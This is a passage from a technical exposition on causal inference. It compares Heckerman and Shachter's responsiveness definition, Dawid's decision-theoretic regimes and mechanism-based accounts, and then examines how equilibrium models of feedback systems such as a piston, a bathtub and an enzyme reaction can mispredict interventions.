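A set of variables C is then a set of *causes for x with respect to the decisions D* if x is unresponsive to D in states limited by C, and no proper subset of C meets this condition. Smoking is a cause of cancer with respect to advice, because cancer responds to the advice, but only through smoking. The advice is also a cause of cancer, so a variable can have more than one set of causes.

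The phrase "with respect to" means that whether something is a cause depends on which decisions we consider. Suppose a gene affects both how people respond to advice and how tobacco affects their lungs. The doctor's advice can't change the gene, so under this definition the gene isn't a cause of anything. It becomes a cause if we add a decision about gene therapy.

In *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (2013), first presented in 1995, Heckerman and Shachter count this as an advantage, because a decision maker doesn't need a causal explanation for dependencies that no available choice can affect. They contrast this with models in which every interaction has to be causal, among which they had included Druzdzel and Simon's work. On the mechanism-based account, the gene is a cause if it takes part in the relevant mechanism, whether or not anyone can alter it.

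The contrast is smaller in practice, since Heckerman and Shachter allow imaginary decisions. A researcher can say that the gene causes cancer by imagining a therapy that doesn't exist yet. But the researcher has to say which therapy, because the answer can depend on it. In Heckerman and Shachter's example, someone might believe that changing a person's chromosomes at conception would alter the risk of breast cancer, but that surgery at birth would not. Sex is then a cause of breast cancer with respect to the first decision but not the second. A modeller who thinks in mechanisms could reach the same result by replacing the single variable "sex" with two, chromosomes and anatomy.

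Simon's causal ordering is also relative, but to the choice of exogenous variables. Heckerman and Shachter describe a gas in a cylinder with a movable lid. Someone can put weights on the lid, which makes pressure a cause of volume, or fix the lid in place, which makes volume a cause of pressure, but cannot do both at once. Each decision makes a different variable exogenous, so here the two accounts differ mainly in wording.

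Heckerman and Shachter's definition and Simon's procedure give different results for a bet on a coin. Let one variable record whether the bet matches the coin and another whether the player wins. If a match always wins, Heckerman and Shachter's definition makes each variable a cause of the other with respect to the bet, because neither can change without the other. Simon's procedure makes only the match a cause of the win, because it solves for the match from the bet and the coin, and then for the win from the match. Heckerman and Shachter point out that any chance of cheating by the person who tosses the coin would break the symmetry under their definition. Still, it seems odd for winning to cause the match in an honest game, and the mechanism-based account handles this case better.

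### A doctor's advice in numbers

The smoking example, with invented numbers, illustrates how much responsiveness and probability can differ. Suppose all the doctor's patients smoke unless they follow advice to quit, and only smokers get cancer. Half the patients carry the gene. Among carriers, 20 percent would follow the advice and 30 percent would get cancer if they smoked. Among non-carriers, 60 percent would follow the advice and 10 percent would get cancer if they smoked. Given carrier status, following advice and being harmed by smoking are independent.

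| | Smoke | Get cancer | Cancer rate among smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| With advice | 60% | 14% | 23% |

Advice affects cancer only through smoking. Yet among smokers, cancer is more common in those who received the advice than in those who didn't, because people who ignore the advice are more often carriers. Heckerman and Shachter stated in 1994 that this kind of limited unresponsiveness implies conditional independence. In 1995 they said that it doesn't, citing a hidden factor of this sort.

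An influence diagram that leaves out the gene therefore needs an arrow straight from advice to cancer. The arrow gives the right probabilities, and advice does change cancer rates, but the arrow doesn't represent a separate mechanism by which advice directly affects cancer. This qualifies Druzdzel and Simon's remark about decision nodes.

### Mapping variables and canonical form

To represent causes correctly in a diagram, Heckerman and Shachter use *mapping variables*, written x(C), which work like the mechanism variables in Heckerman's car example. For example, smoking(advice) represents whether a patient would follow the advice, and cancer(smoking) represents whether smoking would give that patient cancer.

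The second of these raises a difficulty because some patients smoke whatever the doctor says, so neither of the doctor's options reveals what would happen to them if they quit. To define cancer(smoking) for everyone, we need a decision that can set smoking directly. Heckerman and Shachter call such a decision an *atomic intervention*. Its options are to do nothing or to set the variable to any one of its values, and it affects other variables only by changing that one.

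Pearl treated atomic interventions as primitive. Heckerman and Shachter object that we need causal knowledge to recognise one. Suppose someone gives a person a large sum of money and reveals that it is stolen. This makes the person wealthy, but for most people it also affects happiness directly, so it isn't an atomic intervention on wealth. A doctor who pays smokers to quit faces a similar problem, since smokers might also use a large payment to buy better health care.

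An influence diagram is in *canonical form* if every variable that responds to the decisions is a descendant of a decision node, and every descendant of a decision node is a deterministic function of its parents. To build one, we do the following:

1. List the variables, starting with those that don't respond to the decisions.
2. For each responsive variable, choose a set of causes from the decisions and the earlier variables, and add the corresponding mapping variable.
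3. Make the responsive variable a function of its causes and its mapping variable.
4. Decide which of the unresponsive variables, including the mapping variables, depend on one another.

In the example, smoking becomes a function of advice and the mapping variable smoking(advice), and cancer becomes a function of smoking and the mapping variable cancer(smoking). The gene has arrows to both mapping variables, and the misleading arrow from advice to cancer disappears.

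The ordinary influence diagram is enough for deciding whether to give the advice, since it contains the 20 and 14 percent figures. Canonical form is needed for counterfactual questions, such as whether advice would have prevented cancer in a patient who got no advice, smoked and developed the disease. Three quarters of such patients carry the gene, so the chance that the patient would have followed the advice is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.30. Treating the two mapping variables as independent would have given the overall figure of 0.40 instead.

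Mapping variables also help a decision maker judge what information is worth. Before choosing whether to quit, a smoker can't observe whether cancer will develop, but a test of how lung tissue reacts to tobacco smoke could provide evidence about the mapping variable cancer(smoking). The smoker can use the canonical form to calculate the most that any such test would be worth.

Heckerman and Shachter prove that mapping variables can replace the error variables in Pearl's structural equations. This makes an error variable more definite than "all the influences the modeller left out". It also defines "exogenous" precisely as unresponsive to the decisions. But it doesn't make the error variables independent, so it doesn't by itself solve the problem of hidden common causes that affects Theorem 3.

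Allowing dependence can make a model smaller. With four two-valued variables (advice, gene, smoking and cancer), canonical form needs 13 probabilities, one for the gene and six for each mapping variable. Pearl's version needs 31 (1 + 15 + 15) because it makes the gene an argument of both mapping variables, which gives each 16 values instead of four.

They also call x(C) a "causal mechanism" when C is a set of causes for x. In a logic circuit, for example, the mapping from an inverter's input voltage to its output voltage represents the state of the inverter. This isn't quite a mechanism in Druzdzel and Simon's sense, because a mapping variable already has a direction, from C to x, whereas Simon's equations get a direction only from the rest of the system.

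It also isn't clear that Heckerman and Shachter have explained causation without presupposing it. They assume that a decision maker can say whether an outcome would be the same under each choice, and they report that people answer such questions comfortably. But this is the same knowledge that, according to Druzdzel and Simon, decision analysts had left in the decision maker's head. The definition usefully makes this knowledge explicit and precise, but it doesn't explain how anyone acquires it. Someone who knew how tobacco smoke damages lung tissue would have a reason to think state 1 possible.

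### Dawid's regimes

The statistician Philip Dawid also starts from decisions but works with probability distributions instead of individual states. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), he suggests that "assisted decision making" would be a better name for most of what statisticians call causal inference. The aim is to use data produced by other people's behaviour to predict what would happen if the decision maker acted.

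Let T be whether a person smokes and Y whether that person gets cancer. Dawid adds a *regime indicator* F, which shows how T got its value:

- F = 1: someone makes the person smoke.
- F = 0: someone prevents the person from smoking.
- F = ∅: nobody intervenes.

F has no probability distribution because it stands for a choice, not a chance event. We can still say that Y is independent of F, meaning that Y has the same distribution in all three regimes.

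Usually we have data only from the regime without intervention, and nothing in logic connects its distribution to the other two. The connection has to come from an assumption. The simplest is *ignorability*,

$$Y \perp F \mid T$$

which means that once we know whether a person smokes, it makes no difference to the probability of cancer whether the person chose to. If it holds, we can use the observed cancer rates as predictions. Dawid warns that it is often hard to justify.

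The graph F → T → Y represents this assumption. Reversing the second arrow gives F → T ← Y, which represents the different assumption that Y is independent of F, so intervening on smoking has no effect on cancer. Without the regime indicator F, the two graphs are equivalent, and no amount of observational data could distinguish them.

### Arrows as construction lines

Dawid concludes that a graph without regime indicators represents a set of conditional independences, and that its arrows have no other meaning. He warned against reading more into them in a 2010 paper, *Beware of the DAG!* (a DAG is a directed graph without cycles). In *What Is a Causal Graph?*, Dawid (2024) repeats the warning and compares an arrow to a construction line in an architect's plan, which helps with the drawing but corresponds to nothing in the house. Treating an arrow as a real influence is *reification*, or confusing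 the map with the territory. In Dawid's view, much research on causal discovery makes this mistake by finding independences in data, representing them with a graph and then reading the arrows as causes.

Even with a regime indicator, only some arrows gain causal meaning. Suppose A is smoking, B is tar in the lungs and C is cancer. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C are all equivalent. If we add a regime indicator for smoking, the first graph is no longer equivalent to the other two, because it is the only one in which intervening on smoking can affect tar and cancer. The other two remain equivalent, so the arrow between tar and cancer still has no causal meaning in either. A second indicator, for tar, would distinguish them.

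Dawid also objects to informal rules such as "an arrow represents a direct cause". To check whether a graph follows this rule, we would need to know what a direct cause is without referring to the graph, and Dawid knows of almost no work that tries to explain this.

Theorem 3 defines causal arrows by reference to mechanisms in the system, which exist whether or not anyone draws a graph. However, "separate mechanism" is hard to define. Dawid's assumptions are easier to test, because a randomised trial can show whether people assigned to a treatment do as well as people who chose it. But such a trial would be unethical for smoking, so researchers have to justify ignorability there with other knowledge, including knowledge of how smoke affects the lungs.

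Pearl criticised Dawid's approach in 2022 because adding a regime indicator to two equivalent graphs can produce graphs with different causal implications. Dawid (2022), in a reply also titled *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, agreed that this can happen but did not see it as an objection, because a modeller should include the indicators from the start. In Dawid's view, Pearl's causal graphs contain an invisible indicator for every variable, so each variable's table given its parents is assumed to be the same whether the parents' values arise naturally or by intervention. Dawid wants the indicators to be visible so that people examine this assumption and can leave out interventions that make no sense.

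The two disagree more seriously about structural equations. Dawid considers error variables unnecessary for predicting the effects of actions. Dawid also objects to using them for counterfactuals, because different sets of equations that fit the same data can give different answers, as in the example of the worker exposed to a solvent. *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2023), which Robins co-authored, reformulates Dawid's theory and connects it with the potential outcomes approach, which gives each person a separate outcome variable for each treatment.

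### Does smoking cause cancer?

Suppose that 30 percent of people smoke, and that 15 percent of smokers and 1 percent of non-smokers get lung cancer. One explanation is that smoke damages the lungs. Another is that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, while smoking itself does nothing. If nothing else confounds the relationship in the first case, the predictions are:

| Cancer rate if | Smoke damages the lungs | Only the gene matters |
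|---|---|---|
| everyone smokes | 15% | 5.2% |
| nobody smokes | 1% | 5.2% |

All three accounts agree that smoking is a cause under the first explanation and not under the second. They also agree that the observed percentages can't settle the matter. They differ in what they take for granted and what they can define:

| | Mechanisms | Responsiveness | Regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes as given | distinct processes, and which variables come from outside | acts, states and the consequence of each combination | the idea of an intervention, and a distribution for each regime |
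| Defines | the direction of causation | cause, atomic intervention, error variable | causal effect, ignorability |
| Smoking causes cancer if | a process connects them and smoking comes first in the causal ordering | quitting would change the outcome in some possible state | the cancer rate depends on whether someone imposes or prevents smoking |

The three accounts give different answers when effects cancel out. In the earlier example, smoking would give cancer to one person in ten and protect another one in ten. Smoking is a cause under Heckerman and Shachter's definition because some people's outcomes depend on it, and under the mechanism-based account because it takes part in the process that determines cancer. Under Dawid's definition it has no causal effect, since the distribution of cancer is the same in both regimes. That is reasonable for a government choosing a policy for everyone,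 but not for a doctor who might be able to tell the two groups apart. Dawid could include whatever distinguishes the groups as a further variable, but only if someone suspected that it mattered.

Causes that nobody can manipulate are also harder for a decision-based account to handle. Dawid takes manipulation as an undefined primitive, accepts mechanisms as another valid approach, and would like to understand causes that can't be manipulated better. One suggestion is to treat different places or populations, instead of interventions, as the regimes and look for relationships that hold across all of them. Dawid's examples include Mendelian inheritance, which works the same way in every mating, and Newton's laws, which apply to both the tides and a falling apple. These stable relationships look much like what Druzdzel and Simon call mechanisms.

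If the planning program that proposed a cigarette tax used a structural model, it would add the tax to the equation for smoking and leave the equation for cancer alone. Heckerman and Shachter would need to know that the tax affects cancer only through smoking. Dawid would need to know that the cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers would be the same with the tax as without it. Each of these assumptions would fail if the tax paid for new cancer-prevention clinics. A model of mechanisms makes the failure easier to notice, because the programmer has to specify which processes the tax changes, but someone would still have to tell the program about the clinics.

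## Systems with feedback or at equilibrium

In many systems, effects influence their own causes. A high grain price leads farmers to plant more, for example, and the larger harvest brings the price down. Theorem 3 doesn't apply to such a cycle, because a Bayesian network can't contain one. Once the system settles, the equations for its final values often give a graph without cycles, but that graph can be badly wrong about the effects of an intervention.

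### Why a Bayesian network can't contain a loop

If a network contained a loop, the product of its tables might not be a distribution at all. Suppose X and Y affect each other, and each is true with probability 0.7 if the other is true and 0.2 if it is false. The products are:

| | Y true | Y false |
|---|---|---|
| X true | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| X false | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |

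These add up to 1.25. We could divide them all by 1.25, but then the probability of Y given X would be 0.49/0.55, or 0.89, which contradicts the table we started with.

The derivation of the product formula requires listing parents before children, which is impossible in a loop. Dash adds that a graph with cycles may satisfy the Markov condition locally but generally doesn't satisfy it globally. Blom and colleagues report that d-separation still gives correct independences for cyclic models at equilibrium with linear equations or discrete variables, but can fail for other cyclic models.

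A more cautious test called *σ-separation* is valid for many more systems. Suppose A affects X, B affects Y, and X and Y affect each other. d-separation implies that A and B are independent given X and Y. Under σ-separation, knowing a variable in a chain or fork blocks the path only if the path follows an arrow from that variable out of its loop. The path from A through X and Y to B therefore stays open, and the graph doesn't imply that A and B are independent given X and Y.

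Another solution is to unroll the loop over time. This year's price affects next year's planting, which affects next year's price, and no arrow points backwards. The unrolled graph is an ordinary network, but it needs a copy of every variable for every time step. Researchers often have only one measurement of each variable, taken after the system has settled, so they use an *equilibrium model*, which describes the values the variables settle at but not how they get there.

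### A gas under a piston

Dash uses a gas in a cylinder to show what can go wrong with equilibrium models. A piston with a weight on top closes the cylinder and can slide up and down, while a heat bath controls the temperature. When the piston is at rest, the gas pushes up on it exactly as hard as the weight pushes down. Let W be the weight, F the force of the gas on the piston, P the pressure, T the temperature and H the height of the piston. In units that make the constants equal to 1, the equations are

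$$W = w_0, \qquad T = t_0, \qquad F = W, \qquad P = F, \qquad PH = T$$

Causal ordering solves for weight and temperature first, then force, then pressure, then height. The graph is W → F → P → H ← T. If the weight is 5 and the temperature is 50, the pressure is 5 and the height is 10.

This graph correctly predicts the effects of changing the weight or the temperature. Doubling the weight doubles the pressure and halves the height. Raising the temperature to 60 lifts the piston to 12 and leaves the pressure at 5.

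Now suppose someone pushes pins through the cylinder wall to hold the piston at a height of 10. The do-operator deletes the two arrows into H, which leaves W → F → P. But in reality, the pins carry any extra weight, and heating a gas that can't expand raises its pressure.

| With the piston pinned at 10 | Pressure according to the do-operator | Actual pressure |
|---|---|---|
| weight 5, temperature 50 | 5 | 5 |
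| weight 10, temperature 50 | 10 | 5 |
| weight 5, temperature 60 | 5 | 6 |

The correct graph for the pinned cylinder is H → P ← T, plus an arrow from P to F and no arrows from W. The arrow from height to pressure is new, so deleting arrows could not have produced it. An engineer using the first graph would wrongly conclude that heating a pinned cylinder can't burst it.

Simon's account of intervention gives the right answer if the modeller knows how the cylinder works. The pins invalidate F = W, so the modeller replaces that equation with H = 10 and runs the causal ordering again. But the equilibrium graph doesn't show that F = W is the equation to replace.

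Some interventions leave the system with no equilibrium. For example, someone who wants to lower the piston might increase the force on its underside, because in the first graph more force means more pressure and less height. If the person raises a platform inside the cylinder and pushes up with a force of 10 against a weight of 5, the piston accelerates upwards and out of the cylinder, although the equations predict a height of 5. Dash asks readers to imagine the same mistake if H, the height, were instead the level of cancer in a group of patients.

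Whether the error appears also depends on how detailed the model is. A smaller model could include only weight, temperature and height, with H = T/W. Pinning the piston then deletes both arrows into height, and the result is correct because the model omits force and pressure. Adding them makes the model more complete but introduces the error. Dash finds this disturbing because modellers are used to switching freely between levels of detail.

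### Intervening before or after the system settles

The arrow from height to pressure reappears if we model the piston while it is still moving. The difference between the gas's force and the weight makes the piston accelerate, acceleration changes its velocity, and velocity changes its height. Height and temperature determine the pressure, which determines the gas's force, so these steps form a feedback loop. The model must also include friction, because without it the piston would bounce forever.

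To get from this *dynamic model* to the equilibrium model, Dash uses an operation called *equilibration*, adapted from a 1994 paper by Iwasaki and Simon. It sets a variable's rates of change to zero, drops the equations that update the variable from one moment to the next, and applies causal ordering to the rest. Three equations then determine different variables from before:

| Equation | What it determines while the piston moves | What it determines at rest |
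|---|---|---|
| forces on the piston | acceleration | force of the gas |
| force from pressure | force of the gas | pressure |
| gas law | pressure | height |

Each equation has moved one place round the loop, which is why the arrow between pressure and height points the other way.

Dash then asks whether it matters if we intervene before or after equilibrating. A dynamic model M has the *commutation property* if

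$$\text{Equilibrate}(\text{Do}(M, U = u), X) = \text{Do}(\text{Equilibrate}(M, X), U = u)$$

for every set of variables U that someone might fix and every variable X that might settle. On the left, we fix U in the moving system and then let the system settle, as happens in a real experiment. On the right, we start with an equilibrium model and apply the do-operator to it, as researchers usually do. If the two sides differ, the usual method gives the wrong graph.

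The property is certain to fail if a variable X meets these conditions:

- Causal ordering can solve the equations one at a time, both before and after X settles.
- At least one direct effect of X, other than its own rates of change, lies on the loop that leads back to X.

The proof follows the pattern in the cylinder. At equilibrium, one of X's former effects becomes its cause, so fixing X deletes the arrow between them. In the dynamic model, the arrow runs from X to that variable, and fixing X keeps it. Dash also proves that these models always have a set of variables on the loop that, when fixed, prevents X from settling. That proof uses the principle that a variable can settle only if it influences its own highest rate of change. The platform broke that influence by fixing the force.

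Equilibrating X causes no problem if X is *self-regulating*, meaning that it appears directly in the equation for its highest-order derivative. For example, a cup of tea cools at a rate that depends on its temperature. When it stops cooling, the equation for its rate of cooling becomes the equation for its temperature, and every other equation still determines the same variable as before.

Dash conjectures that the property fails whenever X isn't self-regulating and the model includes other variables on its loop, but found neither a proof nor a counterexample. The problem extends beyond pistons, as the cases already covered include weights on springs, objects moving through a thick liquid, circuits with a capacitor, and a common type of amplifier.

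### Pinning the piston and letting it go

Dash concludes that researchers should try to learn dynamic models instead of equilibrium ones. Weinberger, in *Intervening and Letting Go*, accepts the mathematics but disputes what it shows about equilibrium models. They disagree about the *Manipulation Postulate*, which Dash and Druzdzel stated in 2001 and which requires that manipulating a variable in a causal graph remove, at most, the arrows into that variable. The graph for the free piston violates the postulate, since pinning the piston also adds an arrow from height to pressure.

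Weinberger points out that we can also run the experiment in reverse, starting with the pinned cylinder, where height and temperature determine pressure, and pulling out the pins. Pressure and temperature then determine height, which the graph for the pinned cylinder doesn't predict. The do-operator represents inserting the pins, but equilibrium models have no operator for removing them, which Weinberger calls "letting go". The postulate therefore counts the unpinned graph's failure when we insert the pins, but not the pinned graph's failure when we remove them. In Weinberger's view, each graph is correct for its own situation, and it is too strict to require a graph to be right about interventions on every variable.

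This is also why Weinberger sees no reason to expect the commutation property to hold. Dash describes manipulation as a shock that takes a system out of equilibrium, but the do-operator represents a clamp, which holds a variable in place indefinitely. A clamped piston and a free one come to rest in different ways, so it isn't surprising that their graphs differ. The free piston's graph doesn't contradict the dynamic one either, because the two describe pressure and height at different times. Similarly, turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat may raise the temperature five minutes later but not an hour later.

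This defence requires pressure to be a cause of height in the free cylinder, which isn't obvious. A heavier weight raises the pressure only by pushing the piston down, so while the piston moves, the weight affects pressure through height. Weinberger appeals to the role of temperature instead. Once the piston is at rest, the weight fixes the pressure at any temperature, but the height at a given pressure depends on the temperature. Temperature must therefore be acting on height, so the relationship it alters runs from pressure to height. The same reasoning gives the opposite direction in the pinned cylinder. This argument is persuasive for someone who accepts comparisons between equilibria as evidence of causation, but it doesn't supply a clear case of intervening on pressure alone.

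Weinberger is right that the free piston's graph correctly describes the effects of weights and heat, and that the pinned graph is no better in general. In practice, though, the free piston's graph is still dangerous because it doesn't show which variables to leave alone. Weinberger concedes this and recommends dynamic models for identifying them. The argument also works less well for the platform than for the pins, since pushing the piston out of the cylinder leaves no second equilibrium for another graph to describe.

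### Two graphs for one bathtub

Blom and colleagues locate the problem in the graph itself, using a bathtub example from Iwasaki and Simon. Water enters at rate I and leaves at rate O through a drain of size K. The depth D rises when the inflow exceeds the outflow. Depth and gravity g determine the pressure P at the drain, and pressure and drain size determine the outflow. Without the other constants, the equations at equilibrium are

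$$O = I, \qquad P = gD, \qquad O = KP$$

with I and K set from outside. Most people would explain a bathtub by saying that depth causes pressure and pressure causes outflow. Causal ordering gives the opposite sequence, I → O → P → D, with another arrow from K to P. The water level keeps changing until the outflow matches the inflow, so the inflow fixes the outflow, the outflow and the drain fix the pressure, and the pressure fixes the depth.

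If the inflow is 10, the drain size is 2 and g is 1, the tub settles with a pressure and a depth of 5. The table shows where it settles after various changes:

| Change | Inflow | Outflow | Pressure | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| double the inflow | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| double the drain size | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| move the tub to the Moon (g = 1/6) | 10 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
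| hold the depth at 8 with an extra hose | 10 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The graph correctly shows the effects of the first three changes. In the last row, the hose adds 6 units of water per minute to keep the depth at 8, and this changes both the pressure and the outflow. But the depth, D, has no outgoing arrows in the graph, so a reader would conclude that changing it affects nothing else.

We could also hold the depth at 8 by accelerating the tub so that the effective gravity is 0.625. The pressure would then stay at 5 and the outflow at 10, as the graph implies. Both actions set the depth to 8, but the hose replaces the equation O = I and the acceleration replaces P = gD. The instruction "set D to 8" doesn't specify which equation to replace.

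Blom and colleagues therefore use two graphs. The *Markov ordering graph* is the one above, with only variables in it. It encodes independences. Across many tubs whose taps, drains and other features vary independently, drain size is independent of outflow, and once we know the pressure, it gives no further information about depth. The *causal ordering graph* also includes the equations, and groups each with the variable it determines at equilibrium:

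| Equation | Variable in the same group |
|---|---|
| outflow equals inflow | outflow |
| flow through the drain | pressure |
| pressure from depth | depth |

To find what a change can affect, we start at the changed equation and follow the arrows, which lead from variables to groups. For example, if hair partly clogs the drain, the equation for flow through the drain changes. That equation is in a group with pressure, and an arrow leads from pressure to the group containing depth. The clog therefore affects pressure and depth but not the outflow. This method requires the equations to have a unique solution before and after the change.

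Iwasaki and Simon called the graph with only variables "the causal graph", which Blom and colleagues consider a misnomer. In their reading of Dash's result, setting rates of change to zero commutes with interventions, provided each intervention specifies which equation it replaces. The failure occurs in the next step, when the modeller turns the equations into a graph of variables and discards the information about which equation is which.

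Weinberger objects that this approach denies a causal interpretation to graphs that the rest of the literature accepts as causal. But Blom and colleagues' second graph can still do most of what a causal graph is used for, because it predicts the effects of many interventions. They ask the modeller to specify which equation an action changes, as Simon did in his earlier account of intervention.

### What an algorithm learns from settled data

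One might hope that learning the graph from data would avoid these problems. Dash ran simulations to test this, using a constraint-based discovery algorithm.

In the gas simulations, each run started with randomly drawn error terms and lasted up to 1,000 time steps, stopping early if the piston had almost come to rest. Dash stored the values from the start of each run in one database and those from the end in another. Dash tested six database sizes, from 100 to 10,000 records, and seven noise settings, repeating every combination 100 times. A trial succeeded only if the algorithm recovered the expected six-variable graph exactly.

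The algorithm recovered the dynamic graph from the starting values increasingly often as the number of records grew. It recovered the equilibrium graph most often at about 2,000 records and less often after that, though on average it got fewer than one connection and one collider wrong. Dash suspected that the tests caused the decline, because they assumed linear relationships and the gas law isn't linear. When the gas was replaced with a spring, which made the relevant relationships linear, the decline disappeared and the algorithm's results converged on the expected graph in both databases.

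The bathtub is more complicated because its variables adjust at different speeds. In the simulation, pressure settles first, then outflow, then depth, so the expected graph changes three times:

| What has settled | Expected graph |
|---|---|
| nothing | no arrows |
| pressure | D → P |
| pressure and outflow | D → P → O ← K |
| pressure, outflow and depth | I → O → P → D, and K → P |

Dash took 10,000 records at each of 29 points in time and repeated the process 50 times. As time passed, the algorithm recovered each of the four graphs in turn. But at the 13 points between 20 and 750 steps, it recovered none of them in 650 trials. Presumably the depth was still adjusting, so the independences matched none of the four graphs.

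The bathtub example also shows that some equilibrium graphs correctly predict the effects of interventions. The third graph does so over a short period because pressure and outflow are self-regulating. The arrows reverse only when the depth settles.

In both systems, the algorithm correctly finds the independences in data collected after the system settles, but the resulting graph is wrong about interventions such as pinning the piston. Larger samples would only make researchers more confident in the wrong graph. Algorithms that allow for hidden common causes don't solve the problem either, since Dash gives an example where one still gets the effect of a manipulation wrong. The simulations assume that outside disturbances change slowly. Dash drew the errors once per run because drawing new ones at every step would have kept disturbing the equilibrium.

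### Perfect adaptation

Doubling the size of the bathtub's drain increases the outflow at first, but the water level then falls until the outflow returns to its old value. In *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, Blom and Mooij (2021) call this *perfect adaptation*, where a variable responds to a lasting change in an input and then returns to its previous value.

The second example is a viral infection. The immune response grows at a rate proportional to aN − d, where N is the number of infected cells, a is how strongly they activate the response and d is how fast the response fades. At equilibrium, aN = d, so N = d/a. If a is 0.1 and d is 2, there are 20 infected cells. If the body then starts to produce twice as many of the cells that the virus can infect, the number of infected cells rises at first, which strengthens the immune response until the number is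 back to 20. Comparing patients only at equilibrium would therefore show no connection between how fast they produce these cells and how many are infected.

Feedback, as in a good thermostat, produces these independences without any coincidence in the coefficients, so the usual defence of faithfulness doesn't apply to them. In the bathtub, the equilibrium outflow is independent of drain size for any combination of inflow, drain size and gravity that lets the water level settle.

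Blom and Mooij detect perfect adaptation without solving or simulating the equations. They draw one causal ordering graph for the dynamic equations and one for the equilibrium equations. If a path leads from the input to a variable in the dynamic graph but not in the equilibrium graph, the variable adapts perfectly. This holds if the equations have unique solutions and a path in the dynamic graph implies a real temporary response. The test can miss cases, and for some chemical reactions it works only on rewritten equations.

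Experiments can also reveal adaptation in systems that researchers observe only at equilibrium. One sign is that changing the equation for a variable's rate of change doesn't alter its equilibrium value. For example, clogging the bathtub's drain changes the equation for outflow but not the equilibrium outflow.

Perfect adaptation may explain some puzzling results in biology. In one cell signalling pathway, the protein RAS activates RAF, RAF activates MEK, and MEK activates ERK, which inhibits RAS. Blom and Mooij study a model in which the last step is saturated, so that the rate of change of ERK depends only on MEK. At equilibrium, that equation fixes MEK, the equation for MEK fixes RAF, the equation for RAF fixes RAS, and the equation for RAS fixes ERK. The equilibrium graph is therefore MEK → RAF → RAS → ERK, and its first two arrows point the opposite way from those in the biological pathway.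 In simulations, a change in the external signal permanently altered ERK, while the other three proteins returned to their original levels.

Discovery algorithms have produced reversed arrows of this kind from real protein data, including a common benchmark dataset. Blom and Mooij don't claim that their model is realistic, and they acknowledge that a model with so many parameters can fit a wide range of data. Measurement error could also explain the reversals. Still, a reversed arrow in such data may correctly describe the independences at equilibrium rather than be a mistake by the algorithm.

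### Causal constraints models

Structural causal models have a further limitation when the equilibrium depends on the system's initial state. *Causal Constraints Models* (Blom and Mooij, 2018) shows this with a basic enzyme reaction. A substrate S binds to an enzyme E to form a complex C, which releases a product and the free enzyme. New substrate flows in at a constant rate and the product flows out. The reaction never creates or destroys enzyme, so the sum of E and C stays at its initial value.

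With the reaction rates that they use in their simulations, C always settles at 0.36. The other two concentrations depend on the total amount of enzyme:

| Total enzyme (E + C) | Free enzyme (E) | Substrate (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 0.31 |

Setting the rates of change to zero gives one equation for each variable, but the equations for E and C are the same equation with the sign reversed. They therefore allow both rows of the table and many other solutions. We can't use E + C = 1 as the equation for E, because the original equation for E has to hold again when someone fixes C. Blom and Mooij prove that no structural causal model with these four concentrations as its endogenous variables can represent both all the equilibria and the effects of every intervention.

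Their alternative, a *causal constraints model*, attaches to each equation a list of the interventions under which it still holds. The equation E + C = 1 holds unless someone sets E or C. In a simple market, "supply equals demand" holds when someone sets supply or demand but not when someone fixes the price. To model an intervention, the modeller adds an equation for the new value and keeps only the equations whose lists include that intervention.

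These models can also represent a system that never reaches equilibrium. If someone holds C at a value other than 0.36, substrate enters the reaction at a different rate than it becomes product, so the concentrations can't all become constant. The causal constraints model correctly has no solution in this case.

The list is also useful for physical laws. In a cylinder with a fixed height of 10, the pressure P and temperature T always satisfy the gas law, 10P = T. A structural causal model needs two versions of this equation, one for P and one for T. Setting both variables deletes both versions, so the model allows a pressure of 6 and a temperature of 50, which is physically impossible. In a causal constraints model, the gas law holds under every intervention, so the model has no solution for that combination.

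Blom and Mooij prove that every dynamical system has a causal constraints model for which the order of intervening and settling to equilibrium doesn't matter. The result is limited because the model in the proof has a separate equation for each set of variables that someone might fix, and each equation gives the resulting equilibrium. This is close to storing the effect of every action separately, which causal models are supposed to make unnecessary. For systems like the enzyme reaction, Blom and Mooij show how to build a much smaller model from the rates of change and the conserved quantities. The modeller then has to know under which interventions each equation still holds, and that knowledge comes from understanding the mechanisms.

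### The two conditions of Theorem 3 at equilibrium

Theorem 3 requires each family in a network to match a separate mechanism and each root to be exogenous. In the free piston's graph, W → F → P → H ← T, the gas law accounts for the family of height, and the push of the gas on the piston accounts for the family of force and pressure. The family of weight and force is harder to justify, because no process in the cylinder connects only those two. They are equal when the piston is at rest, but this equality results from the whole loop, which moves the piston until the forces balance.

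On a strict reading, the graph therefore fails condition 1, even though it correctly predicts the effects of weights and heat. If we count the balance of forces as a mechanism, as Iwasaki's looser definition might allow, the graph passes even though it is wrong about the pins, so this reading is unsatisfactory too.

As with the road model, we can ask whether an equation would still hold if the others changed. In the bathtub, "outflow equals inflow" still holds if someone opens the tap further or widens the drain, or if gravity is weaker. It fails if someone holds the depth steady with a hose, or plugs the drain so that the tub overflows. An equilibrium equation is thus structural only for changes that leave the feedback working. A graph based on such equations can be causal for those changes and wrong for others, so condition 1 has to specify which changes the modeller has in mind.

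This qualification may apply to most networks. Dash points out that if every cause takes some time to act, any equation between variables at the same moment describes the equilibrium of some faster process. This is usually harmless. If the faster process is self-regulating, as when the pressure in the bathtub adjusts to the depth, the equation can still be structural in the ordinary sense. Problems arise with variables like depth and piston height, which settle only because their effects act back on them.

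Condition 2 also needs more care. Height is exogenous while the pins are in and endogenous once they are out, so each of Weinberger's two graphs can meet the condition only in the situation it describes. An exogenous variable must also stay constant long enough for the system to settle. Conserved quantities are easy to overlook. The total amount of enzyme, for example, doesn't appear in the rate equations, but it helps determine the equilibrium, so the network must include it as a root.

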